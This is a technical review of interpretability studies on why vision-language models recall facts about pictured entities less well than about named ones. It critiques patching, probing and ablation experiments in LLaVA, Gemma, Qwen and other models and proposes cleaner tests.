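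### Familiarity as a confounder

How a model processes a picture cannot affect its accuracy when it is given only the entity's name. Yet name-only accuracy is higher for entities identified early, by 9.5 points with CLIP and 7.9 points with SigLIP. Cohen and colleagues infer that better factual knowledge of an entity leads to early recognition, not the reverse. This is plausible, since a famous person probably appears often both in the encoder's captioned pictures and in the backbone's text. But the name-only results don't rule out a small additional benefit from early identification.

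Familiarity could also produce the smaller relative loss, even if timing has no effect. *ShadowBench* (2026) tests whether language models can retrieve facts they have learned about an entity from indirect descriptions. Popular entities were easier to retrieve this way, and for the largest models this held in every category. A photograph is also an indirect reference, so replacing a name with a picture may impair recall less for a famous actor than for an obscure one, even if the model identifies both at the same layer.

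Familiarity could also have the opposite effect. A model may know more obscure facts about a famous person, and if those facts take more layers to recall, a larger share of them will be lost.

The mix of entity types could also explain the early group's 3-point advantage. In LLaVA-MORE with CLIP, the relative loss is 27% for celebrities, 36% for logos, 49% for landmarks and 66% for paintings, so having few paintings in the early group could be enough to produce that advantage. The order is different with SigLIP, where logos have the largest loss at 58%.

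Results from GraphSeer, the retrieval system that Li and colleagues built on Qwen3.5-27B, show that such comparisons can be misleading. GraphSeer matches a photo to entities in a database and writes the names of the best matches, with facts about the top one, into the prompt. Its score for ranking the right answer was 19 to 47% higher when the top match was correct. But when the researchers put the correct entity first for every photo, the overall score rose by at most 7%. Part of the difference arises because the correction changes only the photos that were wrongly matched. Even so, Li and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining errors lie in recall. Entities that are easy to match also seem to be easier to answer questions about.

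### Whether the early identity reaches the question positions

Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity may be present in the image tokens early but reach the question positions too late to help with recall. The freezing experiment cannot test this because it examines only the image tokens. It therefore does not measure t in the condition t + r ≤ L, since t is the layer at which the model can start using the identity for recall.

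This explanation fits the late critical layers found in the swaps, but those results are for all entities together. Running the swaps separately on early and late entities would show whether their critical layers differ. If the layers are the same, the comparison does not vary the timing that matters, and a similar gap in both groups is no evidence against the sequential account. If the critical layer is much earlier for early entities, the similar gap is a serious problem for that account.

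The explanation also makes the sequential account harder to test. If the gap had narrowed with early identification, that would have supported the account. The gap didn't narrow, but a defender of the account can still say that the identity arrived late. Testing the account therefore requires a measurement of when the identity arrives that is independent of the gap.

Venhoff and colleagues trained their probes on the average state of the question positions while the model processed a factual question about each picture. The probes could read identities early in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and these two models lost little or no accuracy in the separate factual test. Identities became readable late in the three LLaVA models, which lost more than a third of their accuracy. The wording of a question may hint at the class, but all five models faced this kind of question, so hints alone are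 unlikely to explain the difference.

This is the best evidence that early identification goes with better recall, but it compares only five models. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL also had far more multimodal training than the LLaVA models. That training could have made identification earlier and, separately, taught the models to connect pictures with facts. Comparing entities identified early with those identified late within one model avoids this problem, but familiarity could still confound the comparison.

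Research on text-only models suggests that a model can identify an entity early and still fail to recall facts about it. Zhang and colleagues note that higher layers often fail to use a bridge entity even when the model has retrieved it correctly. In *ImplicitHop* (2026), three large language models answered only 37 to 64% of two-step questions correctly from memory without written reasoning, even though they had learned every fact involved. When the prompt supplied the facts under invented names, they answered at least 94% correctly.

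Information can also move too early. Biran and colleagues measured when information about the first step, such as "the performer of Imagine", reached the last position of the prompt. In five of their six models, this happened in earlier layers when the model failed than when it succeeded. In Llama 3 8B's failures, the transfer was first detectable at layer 7.5 on average, but the bridge entity (the answer to the first step) became readable only at layer 11.9. The model may therefore have passed on information before it had finished identifying the entity. However, some of the difference may come from a looser test for transfer in the failed cases, where any change in the output counted, than in the successful ones, where the model had to lose its correct answer.

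### Naming the subject as its own spouse

Cohen and colleagues take the models' tendency to name a pictured person as that person's own spouse or parent as a sign of late identification. But the mistake can also arise when enough layers remain for recall. A question about a spouse requires a person's name, and the image most strongly supports the name of the pictured person. If recall of the spouse is weak for any reason, the model may give the pictured person's name instead. On the parallel account, for instance, the model could have recalled several possible spouses with little support for each. Questions about a country or a date would not produce the same mistake, because a person's name is the wrong kind of answer.

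A model can answer correctly even when the identity is present at the last position. Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity there in 34 to 75% of the two-step prompts that their models answered correctly, and in 25 to 67% of the failures. Mistakenly answering with the subject's name would be better evidence if it were common with pictures, rare when the question names the person, and more frequent for people the model identifies late.

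### Deeper models

On PopVQA, LLaVA-1.6-34B is 18% less accurate when it is shown an image of the subject than when it is given the name, compared with 39% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The two models differ in more than depth, and Cohen and colleagues did not measure the larger model's critical layer, so it is not known whether that model has more layers left after identification.

The improvement is also uneven. For celebrities, the drop in points is almost the same in the two models (17.9 and 20.1), although the relative drop falls from 37% to 24% because the larger model knows more about them. For paintings, the drop nearly disappears and is no longer statistically significant.

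Under the condition t + r ≤ L, adding layers helps only if identification and recall do not take proportionally more layers in a deeper model. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) suggests that they may. It found no evidence that Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models use greater depth to combine more steps. A shallow model's internal states best predicted a deeper model's states at the same relative depth, as if the deeper model spread the same computation over more layers. If doubling L also doubles t and r, the model can recall the same facts as before.

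Larger VLMs do not consistently have smaller gaps either, as the results for the two Pixtral models show. Ashok and colleagues also found that larger models in the same family often improved only marginally on dishes and landmarks.

### When the answer becomes readable

Ashok and colleagues looked at timing directly in a LLaVA model with a 7-billion-parameter Vicuna backbone. They rewrote their questions as four-option multiple choice, so that the first answer token was a letter showing whether the model was right. They used the logit lens at the last position to track the probability of the letter the model eventually chose.

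When the model answered correctly, this letter began to gain probability in earlier layers and ended with a higher probability. Most of the increase came in layers 15 to 25. When most of it came later, the answer was often wrong. Because of the earlier filtering, these errors were mostly failures to connect a recognised entity with a known fact.

This pattern fits late identification but could also arise without it. The curves for failures follow the probability of a wrong answer. A model that has recalled nothing useful must guess between the options, and a guess is likely to gain probability late and reach a lower value. The curves also show when the model settles on a letter, which requires it to recall a fact and then match it to an option, so they do not show when it identified the entity.

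The timing of the successful answers may favour the parallel account. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the picture determines the named entity until about layer 20, so an answer that starts gaining probability at layer 15 would overlap with identification. But many of the entities in this test were everyday objects and dishes, which the model may identify earlier than the people and places in PopVQA.

Two other results from the same paper are limited evidence about timing. In successful cases, the model's internal states became increasingly similar to those in runs where it had both the picture and the name. This similarity is expected near the output because the model answered correctly in both kinds of run. A linear probe at layer 20 detected failures with 93 to 99% accuracy on the four main datasets. However, it used the state at the last output token, after the model had answered, so its accuracy does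 not show that the failure was determined by layer 20 of the first pass.

Li and colleagues found an even later peak in newer models. They asked Qwen3.5-27B relational questions about photos and took its internal state just before the answer began. Without any fine-tuning, they compared this state with stored states for every entity in the database and checked how highly the right answer ranked. The signal was weak before layer 48 and peaked at layer 60 of 64. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B it peaked at layers 24 to 26 of 28, about the same relative depth.

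Li and colleagues see a parallel between the late peak in relational knowledge and the late formation of visual identities that Venhoff and colleagues reported. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B is one of the two models in which Venhoff and colleagues could read the identity from the early layers on, and it has only a small gap. The late peak can therefore occur in a model that appears to identify entities early. The state just before an answer should resemble the answer most closely near the output anyway, and the text-only Llama 2 13B also promotes its answer late. A comparison with questions that name the entity would show how much of the delay, if any, comes from the picture.

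### A cleaner test

A better test would compare entities that the model knows equally well and time both steps on the same factual question. It could work as follows:

1. Keep only facts that the model can recall from the name. Vo and colleagues have a suitable check for failed questions. They ask the question again with the name included and the picture still present, which separates facts the model cannot recall from the picture from facts it does not seem to know at all.
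2. Pair early and late entities of the same type on the same relation, such as two actors and their spouses, with a similar probability for the right answer when the question names them.
3. During the factual question, measure when the identity becomes usable at the question positions and when the answer becomes readable at the last position.
4. Compare how much probability the right answer loses when a picture replaces the name.

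Matching on the model's own answers is safer than matching on fame, because the link between fame and recall varies by model. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2's recall of facts rose from 0.35 for the least popular group of entities, those with the fewest Wikidata entries, to 0.47 for the most popular. Llama 4 Scout's recall stayed at about 0.09 in all three groups.

Decoding alone may not give the right order for the third step, because in Liu and colleagues' longer questions the answer could be decoded before the intermediate entities. Swapping the image tokens during the factual question would provide a check by showing when the picture stops affecting the answer.

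Comparing several photographs of the same person would control for familiarity even better, since the facts to be recalled are the same. If the model identifies Robin Williams at layer 12 in one photograph and at layer 20 in another, the sequential account predicts that it will recall his spouse more easily from the first. The researchers would need to check that the model is equally certain of his identity in both, because a blurred or unusual photograph could weaken recall as well as delay it.

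Researchers could also delay identification themselves by blocking the question positions from attending to the image in the first ten layers, which only slightly reduces LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy at naming entities. If recall starts only after identification at about layer 20, the block should reduce factual accuracy little more than naming accuracy. If recall starts earlier, as the parallel account holds, factual accuracy should fall further. Showing the model an unrelated picture in those layers, instead of blocking attention, would make it less likely that the method itself causes the difference.

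## Too few layers left, or recall layers already passed

Venhoff and colleagues argue that LLaVA models fail because they identify the entity only after the recall layers, not because too few layers remain. To test this, they examined the internals of five of the 14 VLMs in their benchmark. LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and LLaVA-MORE-8B have wide gaps, while Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B have little or no gap. All five answer directly, and Min and colleagues note that such internal analyses have not yet covered VLMs that reason before answering.

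### Estimating which layers matter

Activation patching measures the effect of one component at a time, so testing every component in every layer takes a very large number of runs. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced a cheaper approximation, which uses gradients to estimate what all the separate patches would do. Venhoff and colleagues used it as follows:

1. In the clean run, the model answers the question normally, and the researchers store the output of every attention and MLP sublayer.
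2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors that identify the entity. These are the tokens of the name in the text-only backbone and the image tokens in the VLM.
3. They measure how far the noise has moved the probabilities of the next token. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, L = Σ p_clean · log(p_clean / p_corr), summed over the vocabulary. It is 0 when the two runs give the same probabilities.
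4. They calculate the gradient G of L with respect to each sublayer's output in the corrupted run, which gives the change in L for a small change in that output.

The score of a sublayer at token t is then

a(t) = | Σ G(t, d) · (H_clean(t, d) − H_corr(t, d)) |

where H is the sublayer's output and the sum runs over the dimensions d of the vector. Suppose that an output has only two dimensions, the gradient is (−0.5, 0.2) and the clean output differs from the corrupted one by (2, 1). The sum is −1 + 0.2 = −0.8, so restoring the clean output should lower the divergence by about 0.8, and the score is 0.8. Because the formula drops the sign, a high score means that the sublayer affects the output, not that it helps the model answer correctly.

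Venhoff and colleagues calculated the scores on 100 correctly answered questions per model. They chose the noise level separately for each model, aiming for a divergence of about 2, enough to make the answer wrong without scrambling the output completely. Most models needed noise of one or two times the normal spread of the input vectors, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B needed six times.

In all the backbones, two groups of sublayers had high scores, early ones at the tokens of the name and middle-to-late ones at the last position. This matches what Meng and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL. When given a picture, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B showed the same two groups, with the early group at the image tokens, while the three LLaVA models showed only the late group.

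### How reliable the missing early group is

Attribution patching treats the model's response to a patch as a straight line, and real models bend. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

E = ½ · δᵀHδ + remainder

where δ is the change that the patch makes and H here stands for the curvature of the output score with respect to the patched component. They found that most of this error comes from the layers after the component. An early sublayer has nearly the whole network after it, so the estimates may be least reliable where the LLaVA models' missing group should be. Zhang and Wang propose dividing the size of the curvature term by the size of the estimate. A ratio near 1 means that the error could be as large as the estimate itself. Venhoff and colleagues report no such check.

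Attribution patching can also miss components that matter. *AtP* (2024) describes how this happens when attention weights are saturated, so that a small change has no effect although a full patch would, or when positive and negative effects cancel out. The method did find early sublayers in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL, so it does not always miss them, but only real patches in the LLaVA models could confirm that the early group is absent there.

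The noise may also be a problem. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that random noise can give unreliable results and that the choice of tokens to corrupt can greatly change which components seem important. In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) added noise to LLaVA's 576 image tokens and found that restoring clean states hardly brought back the right answer.

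Basu and colleagues therefore changed the question instead of the picture. For a photograph of the Space Needle, they replaced "this building" in "Which city is this building located in?" with "Taj Mahal". They then copied states from the original run into the altered one to see which restored the answer "Seattle". In LLaVA-7B, the MLPs of layers 1 to 4 had the largest effect, at the tokens of "this building", while in the text-only backbone the MLPs of layers 4 to 7 did.

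If these early MLPs recalled that the Space Needle is in Seattle, LLaVA would be recalling facts long before the picture determines which entity the model names, as the parallel account allows. A simpler explanation is that the altered question is about the Taj Mahal, so the model no longer needs the picture, and restoring the early states of "this building" makes the question about the picture again. The answer "Seattle" could then return even if the model recalls the city at layer 25.

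Basu and colleagues also corrected wrong answers by editing a single early MLP, which raised the average probability of the right answer from 0.07 to 0.82. As with text-only models, a successful edit is weak evidence of where a fact was stored.

The early group in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL is similarly ambiguous. Noise in the image tokens makes the picture harder to recognise and facts harder to recall. Early sublayers at the image tokens could have high scores because they help to recognise the glacier or the actor, while recall happens elsewhere.

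The LLaVA scores also come only from questions that the models answered correctly. If the early group is absent, these models sometimes answer correctly without the early MLPs that their backbones rely on. Some of these answers may be guesses from the picture or the question's wording, but if any are not, later layers must be able to recall at least some facts.

### Moving the backbone's MLP outputs into the VLM

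To test whether the LLaVA models lack the contribution of the early MLPs, Venhoff and colleagues inserted MLP outputs from each original backbone into the corresponding VLM. For each pair of models, they used 100 questions that the backbone answered correctly from the name and the VLM answered wrongly from the picture.

Suppose the VLM gives the wrong country for a photograph of the Perito Moreno Glacier. The researchers give the backbone the glacier's name and store its MLP outputs at the name's tokens over a range of early layers. They then write these outputs into the same layers of the VLM, over the same number of consecutive tokens. The picture has no tokens that correspond to the name, so they must choose where to start. For each possible starting point, they again use gradients to estimate how much the patch would favour the backbone's answer over the VLM's, and they use the point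 with the highest estimate.

Patching at the chosen point corrected 35% of the wrong answers on average, compared with 16% for patching at a random point and 13% for back-patching, which reuses the VLM's own later states. With 300 questions in total, chance could easily explain the 3-point difference between random patching and back-patching, but not the 19-point advantage of the chosen point over a random point.

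The 35% is inflated because Venhoff and colleagues tried several layer ranges and reported the best one for each model. If five ranges each had a true success rate of 30%, the best of five independent tests on 100 questions would average about 35%. Tests on the same questions are not independent, so the real inflation is probably smaller, and it is too small to account for the whole advantage.

The researchers also chose the starting point for its estimated ability to produce the backbone's answer, which was correct on all of these questions. Random patching had no such guidance. Part of the 19 points may therefore come from searching several hundred positions for one that pushes the model towards a known answer.

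Venhoff and colleagues also found that recovery fell for larger layer ranges, which they take as a sign that the early MLPs matter most. This is plausible, but replacing the outputs of more layers also disturbs the model more.

### Access to a fact or the fact itself

The patches may give the VLM the answer itself. Since early MLPs add facts about a subject at the subject's tokens, the backbone's MLP outputs at "Perito Moreno Glacier" probably contain "Argentina" already. If so, the VLM only has to copy the answer to the last position, and its own early MLPs play no part.

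The success of random patching fits this explanation, because attention in later layers could retrieve "Argentina" from many positions. But a random patch also disturbs the model, and that alone may correct some of its wrong answers. Patching in outputs from another entity would help distinguish the two effects. If the VLM answers "France" for a photograph of the glacier after receiving the MLP outputs for the Eiffel Tower, the patches supply the fact. If the Eiffel Tower outputs correct as many answers about the glacier as the glacier's own outputs do, most of the recovery comes from the disturbance.

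The original backbone may supply facts that the VLM lost during multimodal training. Using only questions that the VLM can answer from the name would exclude these cases. Taking the MLP outputs from the VLM's own text run would show whether it still has the mechanism to recall the fact.

Both versions of the sequential account predict that the patches should work. If the model has already passed the recall layers, the patches replace what those layers would have produced. If too few layers are left, the model no longer needs to use them for recall with the patches in place. The missing early group does not distinguish the versions either, because under both, a model that identifies the glacier at layer 20 cannot recall facts about it at layer 5.

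The missing group counts against the parallel account. If LLaVA began recalling facts in the early layers from a rough identification, the MLPs there should have some effect at the image tokens or the question positions. The effect could be too small for attribution patching to detect, but there is no sign of a large one.

### Why back-patching was a weak comparison

Venhoff and colleagues' back-patching results might seem to favour their own version, since extra processing helped no more than random patches did. But their choice of layers made success unlikely:

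| Model | Image tokens copied from layers | Into layers | Layers moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6–16 | 1–11 | 5 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 6–16 | 1–11 | 5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 27–37 | 13–23 | 14 |

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, many of the copied states come from layers where the model has not yet identified the entity. In the freezing experiment of Cohen and colleagues, the model could name a third to a half of its entities only after the image tokens had passed through about 13 layers. A state from layer 13 is copied into layer 8, so layers 1 to 7 receive states from before layer 13, which are not yet sufficient for naming most entities. If recall takes place in layers 1 to 7, the copied states contain little that it can use. This is less of a problem for LLaVA-MORE, which could name a similar share of its entities from the projector's output alone.

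In LLaVA-1.5-13B, the copied states come from a late enough layer, but they are inserted too late to test the explanation that the recall layers have already been passed. The first 12 of the 40 layers process the picture as usual, so any recall layers among them never receive the improved image tokens.

Each patch may also have overwritten what the model computed from the previous one. If the researchers made all eleven replacements in the same run, as their description suggests, layer 2 would process the new image tokens from layer 1, but the next replacement would overwrite the result, and so on up to layer 11. The early MLPs' updates to the image tokens would then be lost, and these MLPs could use the new information only at the question positions.

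### Separate components for pictures and text

Nikankin and colleagues examined in more detail how much a VLM reuses its text-processing components for images. For each task, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and individual MLP neurons that accounts for at least 80% of the model's performance. They found circuits in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B for five tasks, each with a text version and a picture version. In the factual task, the model must name the sport an athlete plays, the country a landmark is in or the instrument a musician plays. The researchers removed pictures that gave the answer away, such as a basketball player holding a ball.

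The text and image circuits shared almost no components at the positions of the name and the picture. The overlap averaged 12% at the question's tokens and was 38% at the last position. These figures exclude the overlap expected by chance.

The overlap figures also exaggerate the separation somewhat, because each is the number of shared components divided by the number that appear in at least one of the two circuits. On the factual task, the image circuit contains 8% of Qwen2-VL-7B's components and the text circuit 2%. In the other two models, the shares are 20% and 5%. Even if the larger circuit contained every component of the smaller one, the overlap would be only about 25%.

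Nikankin and colleagues then swapped parts of the circuits. At the question's tokens and the last position, the components for text and those for images could replace each other with little loss, so the two sets perform much the same function even though they share few components. At the positions of the name and the picture, the swapped components did no better than random ones.

This result complicates the claim that Gemma 3 12B recalls facts from pictures through the same mechanism as from text. Venhoff and colleagues found that the same layers matter for both, but they scored whole sublayers. Nikankin and colleagues scored individual heads and neurons, and found that almost entirely different ones matter at the picture and at the name. Both findings can be correct if some neurons in Gemma 3's early layers process names and others process pictures. The early group at the image tokens would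 then be weaker evidence that Gemma reuses its text-based facts there.

Their back-patching experiments covered many more combinations of layers than those of Venhoff and colleagues, but the results on factual questions were no more encouraging. The table shows the best result found for each model. In each case they moved five neighbouring layers at once, and the last column gives the middle one.

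| Model | Accuracy from name | Accuracy from picture | Gain from back-patching (points) | Share of gap closed | Best source and target layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 73.5% | 68.1% | 0.3 | 6% | 11 to 6 |
| Pixtral-12B | 83.4% | 45.0% | 2.4 | 6% | 32 to 18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80.7% | 66.5% | 1.8 | 13% | 34 to 20 |

Across all five tasks, the share was about 32%. The small gains on factual questions come from the best of many combinations, so even they may be partly due to chance. The gap in this test may also include failures to recognise the person or landmark, since the researchers don't describe excluding such failures. Including them could explain why Gemma 3 12B loses 14 points here and none in the benchmark of Venhoff and colleagues.

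For Pixtral-12B and Gemma 3 12B, the best target was layer 18 or 20, although the search included the first layers. If the missing facts were available only in early layers, moving the image tokens there should have worked best. However, early layers may be unable to use states from so much later in the model, and the gains were too small to show much about which target is best.

As a control, Nikankin and colleagues applied back-patching to the text versions, where the entity's name is present from the start, so any gain must come from extra processing. The image versions gained more on most tasks, but on factual questions, Qwen2-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B gained more from back-patching the text in over half of the layer combinations. A few more layers of processing at the image tokens therefore do little to help recall from pictures specifically.

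When Nikankin and colleagues back-patched more than once, accuracy fell in all but one combination of model and task. More passes should help a model that only lacks layers, but the researchers think each pass moves the states further from those that occurred in training.

### The form of the image tokens

Venhoff and colleagues trace the problem to the projector, whose outputs do not resemble the backbone's word vectors. For each LLaVA model, they compared 10,000 image tokens with the word vectors and found a mean absolute cosine similarity of only 0.06 to 0.08.

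This average is a poor test of whether the image tokens resemble words. If it covers the whole vocabulary, as the paper's description suggests, it would be low even for an image token identical to the vector for "dog", because "dog" is unrelated to most other words. Each image token's similarity to its nearest few words would be more informative.

*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) compared image tokens in 15 VLMs with the backbone's word vectors and with its internal states as it processed about three million picture captions. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five closest matches described the relevant part of the picture. Averaged over models and layers, at least one match did so for 32% of image tokens with the word vectors and 68% with the internal states.

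Before passing through any layer of the backbone, image tokens were most similar to text states from its middle layers, such as 8 or 16. For instance, an image token over a clock tower can enter the first layer resembling the state the model forms for "clocks" when it processes the phrase "stone tower with gold clocks". Krojer and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5-7B and five other widely used VLMs.

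This suggests that early recall might fail because of the form of the information rather than its timing. The early MLPs learned to process words the model had just read. An image token may contain enough to identify the entity, but in a form that normally appears several layers later, so the early MLPs do not add the facts they would add for a name. This mismatch would also explain why LLaVA-MORE lost nearly as much accuracy on entities it could name from the projector's output as on entities that needed more processing.

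But the form of the image tokens cannot be the whole explanation, because Krojer and colleagues also found the pattern in Qwen2-VL-7B, which has a much smaller gap on PopVQA than the LLaVA models. Longer training on pictures may have taught Qwen's early layers to use image tokens in this form. The captions Krojer and colleagues used describe visible things such as towers and clocks, not named people, and they did not test whether the resemblance affects what the model does.

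### When the entity becomes readable

Venhoff and colleagues' probes could identify the class in early layers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but only in late layers of the LLaVA models. The probes covered 50 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The researchers used 2,500 pictures and trained the probes on 20% of them, about ten per class.

GPT-4.1 was told the class of each picture before writing a question about it, so the wording may reveal the class. A question about where a breed originated, for example, suggests a dog. The LLaVA models' poor early results indicate that the wording can reveal only so much on its own. But the better models may interpret the hints sooner, and combining a hint with a vague impression of the picture is easier than recognising the class from the picture alone.

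Venhoff and colleagues do not report running the same probes with blank pictures, which would measure how much the question's wording contributes. They also do not report using the same question for every picture, which would remove that contribution.

Averaging over the question's tokens could also hide early identification in the LLaVA models. If only one token, such as "entity", has received the class from the picture, averaging it with a dozen others makes the class harder for the probe to detect, especially with ten examples per class.

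### Readable information that the model does not use

Even if the class is readable at the question's tokens in the first layers of Gemma 3, the model may not use it there to recall facts. Agarwal makes a similar distinction in text-only models, where information about an entity is available well before it controls the answer.

Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, examined errors on POPE, a test with yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Using the logit lens, Zhang found that the right answer had ranked first in at least one middle layer for 74.5% of the errors in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 91.0% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 68.5% in InternVL3-8B.

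These percentages do not show that the models had worked out the right answer, because the middle layers seem to favour "yes" whatever is in the picture. When a model wrongly answered "no", its middle layers ranked "yes" first at some point in 95 to 100% of cases, which counted as reaching the right answer. When it wrongly answered "yes", they ranked "no" first in fewer than 5%.

To test whether states from the middle layers control the answer, Zhang also copied them from a question the model had answered correctly into one it had answered wrongly. This corrected 0 of 50 errors in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0 of 44 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and at most 1 of 50 in InternVL3-8B for any choice of layer and position. Zhang concludes that the readable answer does not drive the output.

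The design of the test makes this result almost inevitable. Zhang used only pairs of questions with opposite right answers. When the model wrongly answered "no" to one question, the copied state came from the other question in the pair, which it had correctly answered "no", so copying that state was unlikely to change the wrong answer to "yes".

The experiment still shows that a token can rank first in the middle layers without becoming the answer, so decoding alone is poor evidence of what a model will do. A constant bias is less of a concern for Venhoff and colleagues' probes, because always predicting the same class would score only about 2% with 50 classes. But decoding the early information doesn't show that Gemma 3 uses it. To show that, researchers would have to replace the information at the question's tokens with information from another class and check whether the answer to the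 factual question changes.

### Separating the two versions

Research on text-only models gives some indirect support to the passed-layers version. In Llama 3.1 8B, the backbone of LLaVA-MORE, the second recall paths that Hochman and colleagues found ended at layer 13.9 on average. In LLaVA-MORE, the picture still determines the entity until layer 17 or 24, depending on the encoder, and by then processing has already passed most of the alternative recall layers too. Later layers might contain further paths that the researchers did not need to find, since the name was available from the start in the text-only model.

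A direct test would vary the layer at which the name enters the model while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could give LLaVA-MORE a text question with a neutral placeholder for the name, then replace the placeholder's vectors with the name's input vectors after layer 2, 6, 12 or 17. These vectors come from before the first layer, so the early MLPs would not have added any facts to them. If recall can use any layers, accuracy should fall gradually as fewer remain, and the model should still recall most facts when the name enters after layer 12, with 20 layers left. If recall depends on early layers, accuracy should drop sharply once the name enters after those layers.

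Later layers might be unable to read an unprocessed name. The researchers could check this by asking the model to repeat the name, which requires reading it but not recalling anything about it. If the name enters at layer 12 and the model can repeat "Robin Williams" but cannot answer whom he married, the layers that recall his marriages probably come before layer 12.

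## Recall from images when the context contradicts memory

Another way to study when a model recalls a fact is to put a false version of that fact in the prompt. Paraselli and colleagues gave VLMs a short text stating, for example, that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, then asked about the tower either by name or with a picture. The model can follow the text or give a parametric answer, one that comes from its weights. Six of the seven models gave parametric answers much more often when shown a picture of the entity than when given its name, for at least some kinds of fact.

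The false text comes first in the prompt, followed by the name or picture and then the question, so the tokens of the name or picture can take in information from the false text.

### The pairs, the models and the filter

The dataset has 37,970 pairs of an entity and a false statement:

| Entities | Pairs | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 2,856 | Occupation, birth year, nationality |
| Buildings | 16,230 | Country, completion year, architect |
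| Artworks | 18,884 | Artist, current location |

Each text gives three facts about the entity, one of them false. Some of the celebrities come from *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025). In a few worked examples in that paper, most models also kept to their stored knowledge when the prompt contradicted it. With three facts for each of 476 celebrities, the 2,856 pairs amount to two false versions of every fact, so there are fewer independent cases than pairs.

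The seven models are Gemma 3 with 12 and 27 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL with 7, 32 and 72 billion, and Ministral 3 with 8 and 14 billion. For each model, Paraselli and colleagues kept a pair only if, without the false text, the model

1. named the entity in the picture, and
2. gave the true fact both from the name and from the picture.

This left each model with between 1,088 pairs (Ministral 3 8B) and 2,600 pairs (Qwen2.5-VL-72B). Gemma 3 12B, for instance, recognised the building in 256 of the 5,410 pairs about a building's country, and 224 of these also passed the second step.

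The filter keeps only facts that the model can recall from the picture, which removes the usual visual-textual gap. The study therefore shows how models use facts they can recall from an image, but not why they fail to recall others.

### Parametric answers with names and with pictures

The table gives the percentage of parametric answers for the three facts with the largest differences.

| Model | Occupation, named | Occupation, shown | Country, named | Country, shown | Artist, named | Artist, shown |
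|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.65 | 24.56 | 2.23 | 83.04 | 5.56 | 37.41 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.57 | 13.22 | 3.59 | 2.94 | 13.10 | 6.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 25.61 | 60.67 | 21.81 | 34.80 | 3.95 | 52.19 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 42.95 | 59.94 | 80.88 | 83.39 | 24.24 | 63.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.37 | 21.56 | 35.17 | 55.51 | 14.52 | 24.45 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 48.91 | 77.17 | 88.76 | 98.88 | 25.93 | 74.54 |
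| Ministral 3 14B | 59.80 | 74.51 | 91.11 | 98.33 | 37.40 | 84.73 |

Gemma 3 12B almost always gave the false country when the question named the building, but it gave the true country for 83.04% of the pairs when the question showed a picture of it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the true artist for 3.95% of named artworks and 52.19% of pictured ones. In Gemma 3 27B the differences are small, and for artists, parametric answers were less common with pictures than with names. Size alone does not explain this exception, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B still has a 20-point difference for countries.

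For birth years, no model's rates differed by more than about 3 points. Paraselli and colleagues suggest that occupation, country and artist are core facts, which models store more strongly. However, Gemma 3 12B could recall the birth year for 204 of the 322 celebrity pairs it recognised, nearly as many as the 228 for occupation.

Pictures also contain more hints about some facts than others. A building's style can suggest a country and a painting's style an artist, but a portrait gives only a vague idea of a birth year. Paraselli and colleagues checked for hints by repeating their main experiments on each kind of entity separately, and found similar patterns. They assume that countries and artists are hard to infer from a picture, which is doubtful. But hints cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemma 3 27B was tested on pictures from the same collection and showed almost no difference.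 Testing models on pictures of unfamiliar buildings in the same countries would show how much the hints contribute.

Images do not always lead models to favour memory over context. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) presented false evidence either as ordinary text or as an image of that text, and kept the question the same. Most of the 13 models followed the image slightly more often than the text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the image 2.5 times as often on one of the two datasets, while the LLaVA models followed the text more often on both. The effect that Paraselli and colleagues found therefore seems to depend on using a picture to represent the entity, not on a general tendency to ignore the prompt when an image is present.

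### Switching off MLPs at the entity's tokens

To find the cause, Paraselli and colleagues examined the smallest model of each family, using the three facts in the table. They switched off the MLPs at the tokens of the name or picture in five neighbouring layers at a time and measured the margin

M = log P(stored answer) − log P(answer in the text)

If a model gives "France" a probability of 0.6 and "Japan" 0.2, M is log 3, or about 1.1. If the probabilities are swapped, M is about −1.1.

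When an image showed the entity, switching off the MLPs moved the margin strongly towards the false text. The largest shifts came from early layers in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and from layers 9 to 14 in Ministral 3 8B. The margin changed much less when the question named the entity. Paraselli and colleagues conclude that these MLPs add stored facts at the image tokens, but contribute little at the name when the text contradicts those facts.

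The result for pictures has another possible explanation. Without five layers of MLPs, the model may no longer recognise the building, leaving only the text to answer from. Paraselli and colleagues checked that the models rarely gave answers unrelated to either source, but this doesn't rule out a loss of recognition, because a model that didn't recognise the building could still take its answer from the text.

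The shifts were clearest with windows of five and eight layers. In Gemma 3 12B, smaller windows sometimes moved the margin slightly towards the stored answer. No single early MLP seems to be responsible for the effect.

### Blocking attention to the false text

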